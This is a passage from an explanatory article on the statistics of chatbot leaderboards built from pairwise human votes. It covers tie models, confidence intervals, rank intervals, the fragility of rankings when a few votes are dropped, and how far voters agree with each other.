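| A against C | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| B against C | 350 | 150 | 500 |

If we drop the ties, A leads C by 120 points and B leads C by 147, so B ranks first. If we split them, the leads are 108 and 70, and A ranks first. The right choice depends on why voters chose a tie so often. If they saw little difference between B and C, the ties are good evidence that the two are close. If B and C happened to get many prompts that any chatbot can answer, the 350 to 150 result is better evidence of the gap between them.

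On Arena as a whole, the choice matters much less. Chen and colleagues' ratings without ties correlated at 0.999 with their main ratings. Models with similar ratings could still swap places, because if scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, a correlation of 0.999 leaves typical discrepancies of 4 or 5 points.

Splitting ties can also make a lead look harder to detect. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) measured how far the win rate was from 50% in Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes. At the 10th percentile, among the closest pairs, the distance was 13.3 percentage points without ties and 10.5 with split ties. Lee calculated that a 90% chance of detecting the lead would take 186 votes without ties and 300 with split ties.

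Much of this increase comes from how it is calculated. The 186 votes don't include the ties a researcher would collect and throw away, and the formula treats split ties as if they were as noisy as wins and losses. In the example with 200 ties, A has 160 more wins than B under either rule, so the evidence that A is better is practically the same.

### A threshold for noticing a difference

In 1967, the statisticians Rao and Kupper added a threshold to the Bradley-Terry model. A voter picks an answer only if it seems better by more than the threshold, and otherwise calls a tie. With strengths v1 and v2 and a tie parameter ν of at least 1, the probabilities are

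P(1 wins) = v1 / (v1 + ν v2)

P(2 wins) = v2 / (v2 + ν v1)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) v1 v2 / ((v1 + ν v2)(v2 + ν v1))

In this model, a voter declares a tie when the difference between the two answers is too small to notice. The threshold is ln ν on the score scale. If ν is 1, the threshold is zero, so there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

*Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments*, a 1959 thesis from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, had already applied the same idea to Thurstone's model with normal noise, and Glenn and David published a version in 1960. Let d be the gap between two scale values and t the threshold, both in standard deviations of the difference. The first option wins with probability Φ(d − t) and loses with probability Φ(−d − t), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Otherwise, the result is a tie. The thesis's objection to methods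 without ties is that they assume people can perceive every difference, however small.

### A tie as a third option

Davidson's model of 1970 has no threshold. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, give its three probabilities as proportional to

v1 for a win by 1, v2 for a win by 2, and δ√(v1 v2) for a tie

A tie works like a third option alongside a win for either chatbot. Its strength depends on the strengths of both chatbots and on a parameter δ for how readily people call ties. Dividing each option's strength by the sum of all three gives its probability. Two equally strong chatbots tie with probability δ / (2 + δ), so if δ is 1.125, they tie 36% of the time.

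In Davidson's model, the first chatbot wins a decisive vote with probability v1 / (v1 + v2), as in the Bradley-Terry model, so the model is compatible with Luce's choice axiom. The Rao-Kupper model is incompatible with the axiom; for example, if its ν also produces 36% ties between equally strong chatbots, a chatbot with 1.5 times its opponent's strength wins decisive votes at odds of 1.73 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1.

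The maximum-likelihood fit of Davidson's model matches each chatbot's wins plus half its ties, as well as the total number of ties. Firth and colleagues point out that when every pair has the same number of battles, the ranking is the same as in a league that awards two points for a win and one for a tie, whatever the value of δ. Splitting ties in the Bradley-Terry model gives the same order, but with different gaps between the chatbots.

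Neither model can represent a circle of preferences, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Fang and colleagues place both models in a family where the probability of each outcome depends only on the difference between the two scores. If a tie counts as half a win, models in this family satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which rules out such circles.

The two models give these leads, in points, for the earlier votes against C:

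| Model | A's lead over C | B's lead over C |
|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, one tie parameter | 141 | 69 |
| Davidson, one tie parameter | 158 | 103 |
| Rao-Kupper, one parameter per pair | 109 | 97 |
| Davidson, one parameter per pair | 120 | 147 |

With a single tie parameter, the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models both predict around 30% ties for each pair, although the actual rates are 10% and 50%. With a tie parameter for each pair, both reproduce the votes perfectly but rank A and B differently, so a perfect fit doesn't show which ranking is right. In the Rao-Kupper model, B's many ties with C are still evidence that the two are close. In Davidson's model with a parameter per pair, they only show that this pair ties often, and the scores depend on the decisive votes alone.

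### The factored tie model

Ameli and colleagues ran into the same problem with Arena's votes. The platform had gathered over two million votes on more than 150 chatbots in its first year, and the standard Rao-Kupper and Davidson models had errors of more than 10% on ties. A separate parameter for each pair would fix this, but 50 chatbots would need 1,225 of them, and many would have to be estimated from very few votes.

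Their solution builds each pair's parameter from contributions by the two chatbots. In its simplest form, the logarithm of the tie parameter for chatbots i and j is

η_ij = g_i φ_j + g_j φ_i

Researchers estimate each g from the votes and fix each φ in advance. The φ constants come from a cosine formula applied to each chatbot's position in the list, so they carry no information about the chatbots. This model needs only 50 tie parameters for 50 chatbots, and a researcher can add more terms of the same kind for a closer fit. Ameli and colleagues rejected multiplying the two chatbots' contributions because one chatbot with a low value would suppress the tie parameter in all its pairs.

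The factored model reduced the errors on ties by a factor of about 100, and the errors on wins and losses by a comparable amount. These errors measure how well the model reproduces the votes it was fitted to, and extra parameters improve that fit. Accurate predictions of votes left out of the fit would be stronger evidence for the model.

A single parameter probably fits poorly partly because votes that "both are bad" count as ties. Two weak chatbots will get many such votes and two strong ones will get few, even if the chatbots in each pair are evenly matched.

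Ameli and colleagues also allowed for unequal variances and for covariances, which measure how much the impressions of two chatbots rise and fall together. Thurstone's full law includes both, but Case V leaves them out. Their model divides the score gap by the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions before applying the Bradley-Terry, Rao-Kupper or Davidson formula. Since 50 chatbots would need 1,275 variances and covariances, the model builds them from a smaller set of factors.

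Pairwise votes don't determine the individual covariances, so Ameli and colleagues calculated measures of dissimilarity between chatbots, which the votes do determine, and used them to sort the chatbots into performance tiers.

### Equal chatbots or easy prompts?

Two chatbots of very different quality will probably both get the capital of France right, and a voter may call that a tie. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether ties have more to do with such prompts than with equal strength. They used three sets of Arena battles:

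| Type of chatbot | Battles | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 106,000 | 55 |
| With web search | 24,000 | 13 |
| With image input | 30,000 | 17 |

Ties made up 30–40% of each set, a share high enough to suggest that they include "both are bad" votes. Tang and colleagues went through the battles in order, predicted each result from the current ratings and then updated the ratings. They did this with four rating systems: Elo, an online version of Bradley-Terry, and two that also track uncertainty, Glicko-2 and TrueSkill. They predicted a tie when the two chatbots' chances of winning were close enough, setting that threshold on the first 5% of battles and testing on the rest.

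They then repeated the test without updating the ratings after ties, but still had the systems predict them. Accuracy rose in relative terms by an average of 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. With Bradley-Terry on the search battles, for example, it went from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random didn't help, so the gain didn't come just from using less data. The result favors dropping ties over splitting them in systems that update after each vote, but they didn't test Davidson's model or Arena's full fit.

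In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for subjectivity, which are the most likely to have a single correct answer. Differences in the chatbots' ratings had almost no effect on ties, except that ties were 4% to 11% rarer in the tenth of battles with the largest differences.

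Tang and colleagues concluded that ties mostly don't indicate equal strength. Their evidence about prompts is fairly good, but the weak effect of rating gaps on ties supports their conclusion less than it seems to, because the standard models also predict a weak effect for closely matched chatbots. The table below assumes that equally strong chatbots tie 36% of the time.

| Stronger chatbot's share of decisive votes | Ties, Rao-Kupper | Ties, Davidson |
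|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| 60% | 35.3% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 31.2% | 32.8% |
| 90% | 20.2% | 25.2% |

Ties become much rarer only when one chatbot is far better. Lee's data contained many such pairs, and in the median pair the better chatbot won 82% of the decisive votes. The median tie rate in that data was 11.4% for all pairs, but 21.1% for well-matched pairs, meaning those within 10 percentage points of an even split. Bakshi and colleagues also found more ties between related chatbots than between unrelated ones.

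Both explanations can be true. An easy prompt shrinks the difference between two answers, so voters are less likely to notice it. A tie on such a prompt shows that the chatbots are close on that prompt, but it is weak evidence of how they compare on harder ones. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend that rating systems account for the prompt.

### What a "both are bad" vote adds

Unlike a choice between two answers, a vote that both are bad depends on how good the answers are. Chen and colleagues describe it with the condition

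max(q1, q2) < r

where q1 and q2 are the qualities the voter perceives and r is the minimum the voter will accept. The voter rejects both answers if even the better one falls short.

Suppose two poor chatbots split their decisive votes evenly, and so do two excellent ones. If nobody has compared the poor chatbots with the excellent ones, decisive votes can't show which pair is better. But if voters say both answers are bad in 60% of battles between the poor chatbots and in 5% of battles between the excellent ones, the difference is obvious.

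One could estimate each chatbot's failure rate from these votes. Suppose voters reject both answers in 10% of battles between A and B, 8% between A and C, and 20% between B and C. If each chatbot fails independently of its opponent, each figure is the product of two failure rates. The only solution is that A fails 20% of the time, B 50% and C 40%. In practice, both chatbots often fail on the same hard prompts, so this calculation would tend to overstate the failure rates.

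A leaderboard loses all this information when it treats "both are bad" as a tie. *CoArena* records ties and "both are bad" votes separately but counts both as ties in its ratings, on the grounds that neither expresses a preference. Neither does, but giving each chatbot half a win pulls their scores together. If the 200 ties between A and B in the first example were all rejections, A's lead would still fall from 70 points to 56, although failing on the same hard prompts is no evidence that A and B are equally good at the rest. A leaderboard could avoid this by leaving these votes out of the scores and publishing the rejection rate separately.

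In *Human level representation?*, an online discussion of Arena's leaderboard, one user suggested counting "both are bad" as a loss for both chatbots to an imaginary perfect AI, which would get its own score. As described, the perfect AI would never lose, so its maximum-likelihood score would be infinite. Counting each decisive vote as the winner's victory over an imaginary "acceptable" chatbot would solve this problem, but the winning answer may not be acceptable, because voters sometimes pick the better of two poor answers.

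Any such measure also depends on voters keeping the same standard, but Chen and colleagues found that voters rejected the same unchanged pairs more often over time.

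## How much uncertainty a limited number of votes leaves

If a site collected a new set of votes from the same kinds of people on the same kinds of prompts, the scores would differ slightly. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Over many repetitions, intervals built this way contain the true value about 95% of the time.

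### The standard error of a score gap

Suppose two chatbots have met n times and the first wins with probability p. The standard error of the gap between their scores, in log-odds, is

1 / √(n p (1 − p))

Multiplying the log-odds gap between two chatbots by 173.7 converts it to Elo points. If the two are evenly matched, the 95% interval for the gap after n votes between them is about ±681/√n points, which is ±68 for 100 votes and ±7 for 10,000. Halving the width takes four times as many votes.

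In the example with 100 votes per pair, A beat B 60 to 40, and the full fit gave A a lead of 72 points. Based on the direct votes alone, the lead would be 70 points, with an interval from about 1 to 140.

The 200 votes involving C give a second estimate of A's lead over B, which equals A's lead over C minus B's lead over C. This estimate is less precise because the variances of the two estimated leads add. The fit combines both estimates of A's lead over B and gives more weight to the more precise one.

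| Votes used | Standard error of A's lead over B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 between A and B | 35.5 points | ±70 |
| 200 involving C | 51.9 points | ±102 |
| All 300 | 29.3 points | ±57 |

With all the votes, A's estimated lead is 72 points, give or take 57, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 130. The 200 votes involving C add as much precision as 47 more direct votes would. On a leaderboard with hundreds of chatbots, most of the evidence about any pair is indirect.

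### Bootstrap, model-based and sandwich intervals

The figures in the table come from the model-based formula, which assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is true. Under the model, a vote has a variance of p(1 − p), so the formula needs only the fitted probabilities and the number of battles.

The bootstrap instead imitates the collection of new votes. A program draws 300 votes at random from the 300 real ones, putting each one back after drawing it, so some votes appear more than once and others not at all. It fits the scores to the new set, then repeats the process many times. The spread of the resulting leads shows how much A's lead would vary. Chiang and colleagues tested a version called the pivot bootstrap, which mirrors the resampled leads around the original estimate. For example, if the original lead is 72 points and 95% of the resampled leads lie between 17 and 133, the interval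 runs from 11 to 127.

The sandwich formula gets by without resampling and without assuming that the model is true. It measures how far the actual votes fell from the model's predictions. For a single pair, the two formulas for the variance of the gap are

model-based: 1 / sum of p(1 − p)

sandwich: sum of (y − p)² / (sum of p(1 − p))²

where y is the result of a vote and both sums run over all votes. If the model is right, (y − p)² averages p(1 − p) and the formulas agree. The name comes from the version for many chatbots, in which the measured variation stands between two copies of the same matrix.

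The model-based and sandwich formulas give different intervals when a tie counts as half a win for each chatbot. In the earlier example with 480 wins for A, 320 for B and 200 ties, this gives A a lead of 56 points. The model-based interval is ±22 points because that formula treats ties as if they varied as much as wins and losses. The sandwich formula accounts for their smaller variation and gives ±19 points.

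If the product rule fails, though, the sandwich formula only gives an interval for the scores that the same fit would produce with unlimited votes, and it doesn't correct the model itself.

In the three-chatbot example, the model fits well and the sandwich formula also gives ±57 points. Chiang and colleagues found that bootstrap and sandwich intervals often looked identical on Arena's votes. They chose the sandwich intervals because these were more stable in small samples, though wider, and slightly narrower in large ones. When they simulated votes from known scores, the intervals contained those scores about as often as intended, whatever the number of chatbots. The simulated votes followed the Bradley-Terry model, so this doesn't show how the intervals perform when the model is wrong.

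Although the paper appeared in 2024, the public leaderboard used the bootstrap until 23 July 2025. Arena then switched to a closed-form equation, which gives the interval in a single calculation. It switched because the bootstrap refits every score many times, which takes a lot of computation with so many battles. The new equation also accounts for the reweighting of votes.

### How many votes a small lead needs

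Researchers planning a comparison often aim for 80% power at the 5% level. This means that if the lead is real, they have an 80% chance of a result so lopsided that equal chatbots would produce one like it at most 5% of the time. The number of direct decisive votes needed is about

n = ((0.98 + 0.84 √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

A 10-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 51.4%. The numerator is then about 1.40 and the denominator 0.0144, and squaring their ratio gives roughly 9,500 votes.

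| Lead in points | Win rate | Direct decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% | 237,000 |
| 4 | 50.6% | 59,000 |
| 7 | 51.0% | 19,300 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 98 |

Comparing two chatbots through other opponents takes more votes than comparing them directly. If two chatbots 10 points apart never met and faced only evenly matched opponents whose scores were already well known, each would need about 19,000 votes. The total of 38,000 is four times as many as direct battles would need.

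Leads at the top of Arena's leaderboard are often this small. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in its text ranking with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The chatbots ranked seventh to tenth were within 2 points of one another. The ranking used 9.2 million votes, but spread over 427 chatbots.

A week earlier, Carbon had led by 4 points, based on 4,273 votes against all its opponents together, of which 3,309 were decisive. Reliably detecting a true 4-point lead would take about 59,000 decisive votes from direct comparisons of the two Google chatbots. IT之家's weekly report on Arena's rankings, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), sensibly described the two chatbots as joint leaders.

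New chatbots have the widest intervals. In early September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 entered the ranking with a score of 1,504, ±11, from 2,906 votes, according to IT之家. By mid-November it had 20,511 votes and a score of 1,502, ±5. With seven times as many votes, the interval was slightly less than half as wide, close to what the square-root rule predicts.

### Arena's rank spread

Arena publishes two kinds of rank. The raw rank is simply a chatbot's position when the scores are sorted. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst rank the chatbot could have, given everyone's confidence intervals. Arena defines its two ends as

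best rank = 1 + number of chatbots whose whole interval lies above this one's

worst rank = 1 + number of other chatbots whose interval reaches above the bottom of this one's

The best rank assumes that this chatbot's true score is at the top of its interval and that all the others are at the bottom of theirs. The worst rank assumes the reverse. These were the top four in Arena's text ranking in mid-November 2026:

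| Chatbot | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1 to 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1 to 3 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1 to 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3 to 10 |

Rank spreads are much wider lower in the ranking, where the scores are closer together. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 24th with 3,995 votes and an interval of ±10 points, and its rank spread ran from 9 to 50.

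### Why overlapping intervals don't prove a tie

Carbon's interval runs from 1,516 to 1,536 and Muse Wonder's from 1,505 to 1,517. They overlap slightly, so Arena's rule allows Muse Wonder to be first. But that would require Carbon's true score to be near the bottom of its interval and Muse Wonder's to be near the top, and two such errors in opposite directions are unlikely to occur together.

A better test is whether the interval for the gap between the two scores excludes zero. If the errors in the scores are independent, their variances add, so the interval for the gap is ±√(10² + 6²), or about ±12 points. Carbon leads by 15 points, so the interval for its lead runs from 3 to 27 and excludes zero. When two chatbots have intervals of ±5 each and one leads by between 7 and 10 points, their intervals overlap, but the interval for the gap still excludes zero.

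Whether two intervals overlap can even depend on where the scale starts. The table shows the three-chatbot example under the two usual conventions.

| Convention | A's score | B's score | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores add up to zero | 72 ± 34 | 0 ± 33 | 72 ± 57 |
| C fixed at zero | 145 ± 59 | 72 ± 57 | 72 ± 57 |

Both rows use the same votes, but the intervals for A and B are separate in the first row and overlap widely in the second. When C is fixed at zero, uncertainty about C's strength widens the intervals for A and B, but not the interval for the difference in strength between A and B.

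Arena goes further and describes two chatbots as tied if their rank spreads overlap. This doesn't follow from its own rule. The spreads of Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 both include third place, but Carbon's interval lies entirely above Opus's, so Opus can be third only if it is behind Carbon.

When the interval for a gap includes zero, the chatbots may still differ, but there are too few votes to tell which is better. Carbon's 4-point lead over Argon has an interval of about ±11, so Carbon could be anywhere from 7 points worse to 15 points better.

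### Intervals for all ranks at once

A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true score. On a leaderboard with 427 chatbots, about 21 intervals would miss even if every assumption behind them were correct. This matters for ranks because a chatbot's rank depends on the scores of all the others.

Chiang and colleagues dealt with this by constructing a region that contains all the true scores at once with 95% probability. In the ranking derived from this region, no chatbot's best possible rank is worse than its true rank, also with 95% probability. But for 50 chatbots, a region of this kind allows each score to vary about four times as far as its ordinary interval does. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate equally among the scores, would widen the intervals by a factor of only 1.7. In a test that repeatedly sampled from Arena's past votes, the region's intervals always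 contained the scores fitted to the full data, a sign that they were wider than necessary.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, worked with the gaps instead. Their method tests each chatbot against every other one, using the standard error of the gap. The best possible rank is one plus the number of chatbots that are significantly better, and the number that are significantly worse sets the worst possible rank in the same way. Since 45 chatbots mean 44 opponents for each, some gaps would look significant by luck, so the method applies Holm's correction. This correction compares the smallest p-value with the permitted error rate divided by 44, the next with the rate divided by 43, and so on, and stops at the first failure. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the chatbot had no real advantage.)

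They tried the method on a public set of about 140,000 Arena battles, limited to the 45 chatbots with more than 2,000 battles each. For 23 chatbots, the new interval was identical to Arena's rank spread. For 21 it was wider, usually by one to three places, and for the chatbot in last place it was one place narrower.

| Chatbot | Raw rank | Arena's rank spread | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
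| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| o3 | 2 | 2 to 7 | 2 to 7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20 | 14 to 24 | 11 to 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32 | 27 to 32 | 25 to 35 |
| Magistral Medium | 45 | 43 to 45 | 44 to 45 |

Arena's simpler rule does so well because two errors in it partly cancel out. It doesn't correct for the number of comparisons, which makes the spreads too narrow, but it counts one chatbot as ahead of another only if their intervals don't overlap, which makes the spreads too wide. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, the no-overlap requirement means a lead must be 2.8 standard errors of the gap instead of 1.96. Holm's correction starts at about 3.25 for 45 chatbots, so the two rules often agree. With 427 chatbots it would start at about 3.9, and Arena's spreads would probably be too narrow by a larger amount.

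Neuhof and Benjamini's method gives each chatbot's interval at least a 95% chance of containing its true rank, but one or two of the 45 intervals could still be wrong. As Neuhof and Benjamini point out, a separate guarantee for each chatbot also doesn't cover picking one because of its result, as someone does who looks only at the chatbot that came first. To be 95% sure that all 45 intervals are right, one could correct for all 1,980 one-sided tests together, which raises the required lead to about 4 standard errors.

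Applying the bootstrap directly to ranks can be unreliable when some models are equally good. In simulations with known performance, Neuhof and Benjamini found that bootstrap rank intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no two models were equal, but only 66% of the time when some were. If two chatbots are equal, they share two places, and a correct interval for either has to include both. But one of them will have come out ahead in the original votes by luck, and it tends to stay ahead when those votes are resampled.

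### Dropping a handful of votes

Another way to test a ranking is to look for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change it. Trying every combination would take far too long, so Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*) estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two chatbots' scores. They then removed the most influential votes and fitted the scores again. This refit confirmed every change they report, but the method can miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the ranking.

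In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough to move first place from one version of GPT-4 to another. Removing three changed which chatbots were in the top five. The table shows how many votes or games had to be removed to change first place in this and other datasets.

| Data | Votes or games | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% |
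| Vision Arena (prompts with images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| Men's professional tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

GPT-4-1106-preview lost both of the decisive Arena votes to much weaker chatbots, Vicuna-13b (ranked 43rd) and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (ranked 45th). Upsets like these influence the fit most because a vote's effect grows with the difference between the result and its predicted probability. A loss that had a 5% chance counts almost twice as much as a loss between equals.

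The finding is less alarming than it sounds, because removing one such upset raises the score of a chatbot with 5,000 votes by only about 0.2 points. The two versions of GPT-4 were therefore probably less than a point apart, and a standard error would already have shown that their order was uncertain. Huang and colleagues also found that rankings are most fragile where scores are close.

However, they got similar results with rankings based on confidence intervals. In some of the data, one chatbot was alone in first place, and removing a small share of the votes changed that. This is a more serious problem, because such rankings are supposed to allow for chance.

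Removing chosen votes is also a much harsher test than chance variation. Suppose A wins 505,000 of a million battles with B. This lead is only about 3.5 points, but it is ten standard errors from zero, so luck can't explain it. Removing 10,000 of A's wins, 1% of the votes, would still erase it. More votes would shrink the standard error but not the share of votes one would have to remove.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, was more robust than Arena because experts voted on it. But MT-bench also compared only six chatbots, so its leaders may simply have been further apart. Basketball results were almost as fragile as Arena's votes, which shows that fragility can arise without careless voting.

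### What the intervals leave out

The usual formulas treat every vote as a separate piece of evidence. As Fang and colleagues note, statistical work on the Bradley-Terry model often assumes that results are independent once we know which pairs met. Votes by the same person are not, because someone who likes short answers will favor them every time. If each voter casts m votes and the correlation between two votes by the same voter is r, the variance grows by a factor of

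1 + (m − 1)r

With ten votes per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the correct interval is 38% wider than the published one. If 100 people cast 100 votes each and never change their minds, the 10,000 votes carry as much information as 100 independent votes. A researcher can account for the correlation by resampling voters instead of votes in the bootstrap, or by adding up each voter's deviations before squaring them in the sandwich formula. Both corrections require knowing which votes came from the same person.

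Shared prompts cause the same problem. Suppose a study collects 500 votes on each of 20 prompts, and A wins nearly all the votes on 11 of them and B wins nearly all on the other nine. With 10,000 votes, the formula gives an interval of about ±7 points, but another 20 prompts could easily favor B. For the same reason, the fact that MT-bench's ranking is robust to removing votes doesn't show how it would change with a different 80 questions.

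The intervals also assume that all votes come from the same population of voters and prompts. In May 2026, when Arena began counting battles inserted into direct chats, it reported that the additional votes would narrow the confidence intervals. It also reported that these battles involve longer and harder prompts and more coding, and that scores could shift slightly. The intervals thus narrowed while the mix of prompts was changing, and their width reflects only the number of votes.

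## Disagreement, carelessness and changing standards among voters

Suppose 60 of 100 voters pick chatbot A over chatbot B. The other 40 votes may come from people who wavered and would pick A next time, people who clicked without reading, or people who prefer B. If the votes were collected over a year, the voters' standards may also have changed. A confidence interval treats all of this variation as chance, but only part of it averages out as more votes come in.

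| Source of variation | What more votes do |
|---|---|
| One voter's inconsistency | It averages out |
| Careless votes | Their scatter averages out, but they still pull win rates towards 50% |
| Real differences between voters | The score settles on an average of whoever votes |
| Change over time | It remains, and a longer collection period mixes more standards |

It is unknown how often Arena voters would contradict their own earlier votes, because the site doesn't show people the same two answers twice. Researchers do measure how often different people agree, but that depends on inconsistency, carelessness and differences in taste all at once.

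### How often voters agree

Chiang and colleagues asked experts, who were Berkeley graduate students, to judge 160 randomly chosen Arena battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13b, and another 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts didn't know which chatbot had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and typically spent three to five minutes on each battle.

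| Who agreed | Battles with Llama-2-13b | Battles with GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the crowd's votes were of decent quality. They attributed most of the disagreement between experts to prompts without a single right answer, and most of the crowd's extra disagreement to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

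Much of this agreement would be expected by chance, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of these battles and two people who both usually pick it will often agree. Against Llama-2-13b, it won 81.2% of the crowd's votes and 89.4% of the first expert's. If there were no ties and the crowd and the expert had voted independently, they would have agreed 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106, or 74.6%, of the time. They agreed 72.8% of the time. The two experts agreed with each other 89.8% of the time, compared with 79.1% expected by chance. In the battles with GPT-3.5-Turbo, however, the crowd agreed with the second expert more often than the first expert did.

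The crowd and the experts agreed on which chatbot was better overall, but much less on which battles that chatbot had lost. Agreement on the better chatbot matters more for a leaderboard. The crowd's win rates for GPT-4-Turbo were also closer to 50% than either expert's, as you would expect if some voters chose carelessly or missed errors.

Newer studies show that agreement depends heavily on the question. Many report kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people compared 100 pairs using a set protocol and four possible labels. Kappa between any two raters was between 0.67 and 0.77, and all three chose the same label for 70 of the pairs.

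People agree far less on matters of taste. Zhao and colleagues recruited four motivated computer science students, gave them unlimited time and let them ask for clarification. The students compared answers to questions such as how to improve the education system, judging qualities like reasoning and organization separately. Kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 and was low even when one chatbot was much stronger than the other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which argument was more persuasive only 56% of the time, although both had passed two attention checks.

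An average over many people can be reliable even when individuals often disagree. If 67% of the public preferred one argument in every pair, two random people would agree about 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²), but a vote among 100 random people would almost certainly favor the more popular argument. Zhao and colleagues likewise expect people who disagree about single answers to agree more about which chatbot is better overall.

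Some disagreements are also mild. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could declare a tie. Two people gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they picked opposite winners only 10% of the time. In most disagreements, one person picked a winner and the other declared a tie.

### What random votes do to the scores

Suppose a share r of all votes are coin flips. If careful voters prefer A to B with probability p, the site will observe a win rate of

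(1 − r)p + r/2

With 20% coin flips, a 70% win rate becomes 0.8 × 70% + 10%, or 66%. A's lead falls from 147 points to 115.

| Win rate among careful voters | Lead | Win rate with 20% coin flips | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 points | 58% | 56 points |
| 70% | 147 points | 66% | 115 points |
| 90% | 382 points | 82% | 263 points |
| 99% | 798 points | 89.2% | 367 points |

The effect is much stronger for large leads, since no chatbot can win more than 90% of its battles if a fifth of the votes are random. Random votes also violate the product rule, just as voters who saw no difference violated Thurstone's Case V. If careful voters follow the rule and prefer A to B and B to C 90% of the time each, the random votes lower both rates to 82%. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that A will beat C 95.4% of the time, but the actual rate would be 89%.

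Random votes favor neither chatbot, unlike deliberate false votes, so they don't change which one wins more often in the long run. But they make it harder to establish which one is better. If random votes lower chatbot A's win rate against B from 60% to 58%, detecting that A is better takes about 56% more votes.

Zhao and colleagues tested how careless votes affect rankings by replacing some of about 55,000 Arena votes with random ones and recomputing the ranking. With 10% random votes, the three chatbots they followed moved differently: Llama-2-13b rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b fell from 36th to 41st and Llama-2-7b stayed at 21st. Since one chatbot rose and another fell, the most likely explanation is chance variation among closely spaced scores. The experiment is good evidence that such ranks are fragile, but weaker evidence that careless voting favors particular chatbots. Nobody knows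 how many real votes are careless.

### Telling careless voters from unusual ones

Chiang and colleagues proposed a test for abnormal voters. For each vote, it calculates a p-value for how unusual the choice is compared with earlier votes on the same two chatbots. It then adds up −2 ln p over the person's votes and flags the person if the total exceeds a threshold. The test checks the total at five random points in a person's first 100 votes, so that voters can't plan their votes to avoid being flagged.

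They tried the test on 25 people whose prompts were plainly abnormal, such as someone who had typed "hi" 100 times, and on 25 ordinary voters with at least 50 votes each. At one setting, it flagged 13 of the abnormal voters and one of the ordinary ones. The abnormal voters it missed behaved normally some of the time. Votes between evenly matched chatbots provide little evidence for the test, because random votes then look like ordinary ones. The evidence is also limited because the average voter in their data had cast fewer than three votes.

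Other methods give unreliable voters less weight instead of removing them. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes several, including a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which voter u prefers the first chatbot with probability

1 / (1 + e^−γ_u(s1 − s2))

The extra number γ_u is the voter's sensitivity. When two chatbots' scores differ by 1, a voter with a sensitivity of 1 picks the higher-scoring chatbot 73% of the time, a voter with 0.5 picks it 62% of the time, and a voter with 0 picks it 50% of the time. Fitting the model estimates the sensitivities and the chatbots' scores together from the votes.

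*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applied this model to AI judges. In simulations where the judges differed in sensitivity, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model produced biased scores. As comparisons accumulated, its 95% intervals shrank but the bias remained, so the intervals contained the true scores less and less often. The intervals from the model with sensitivities contained the true scores close to 95% of the time.

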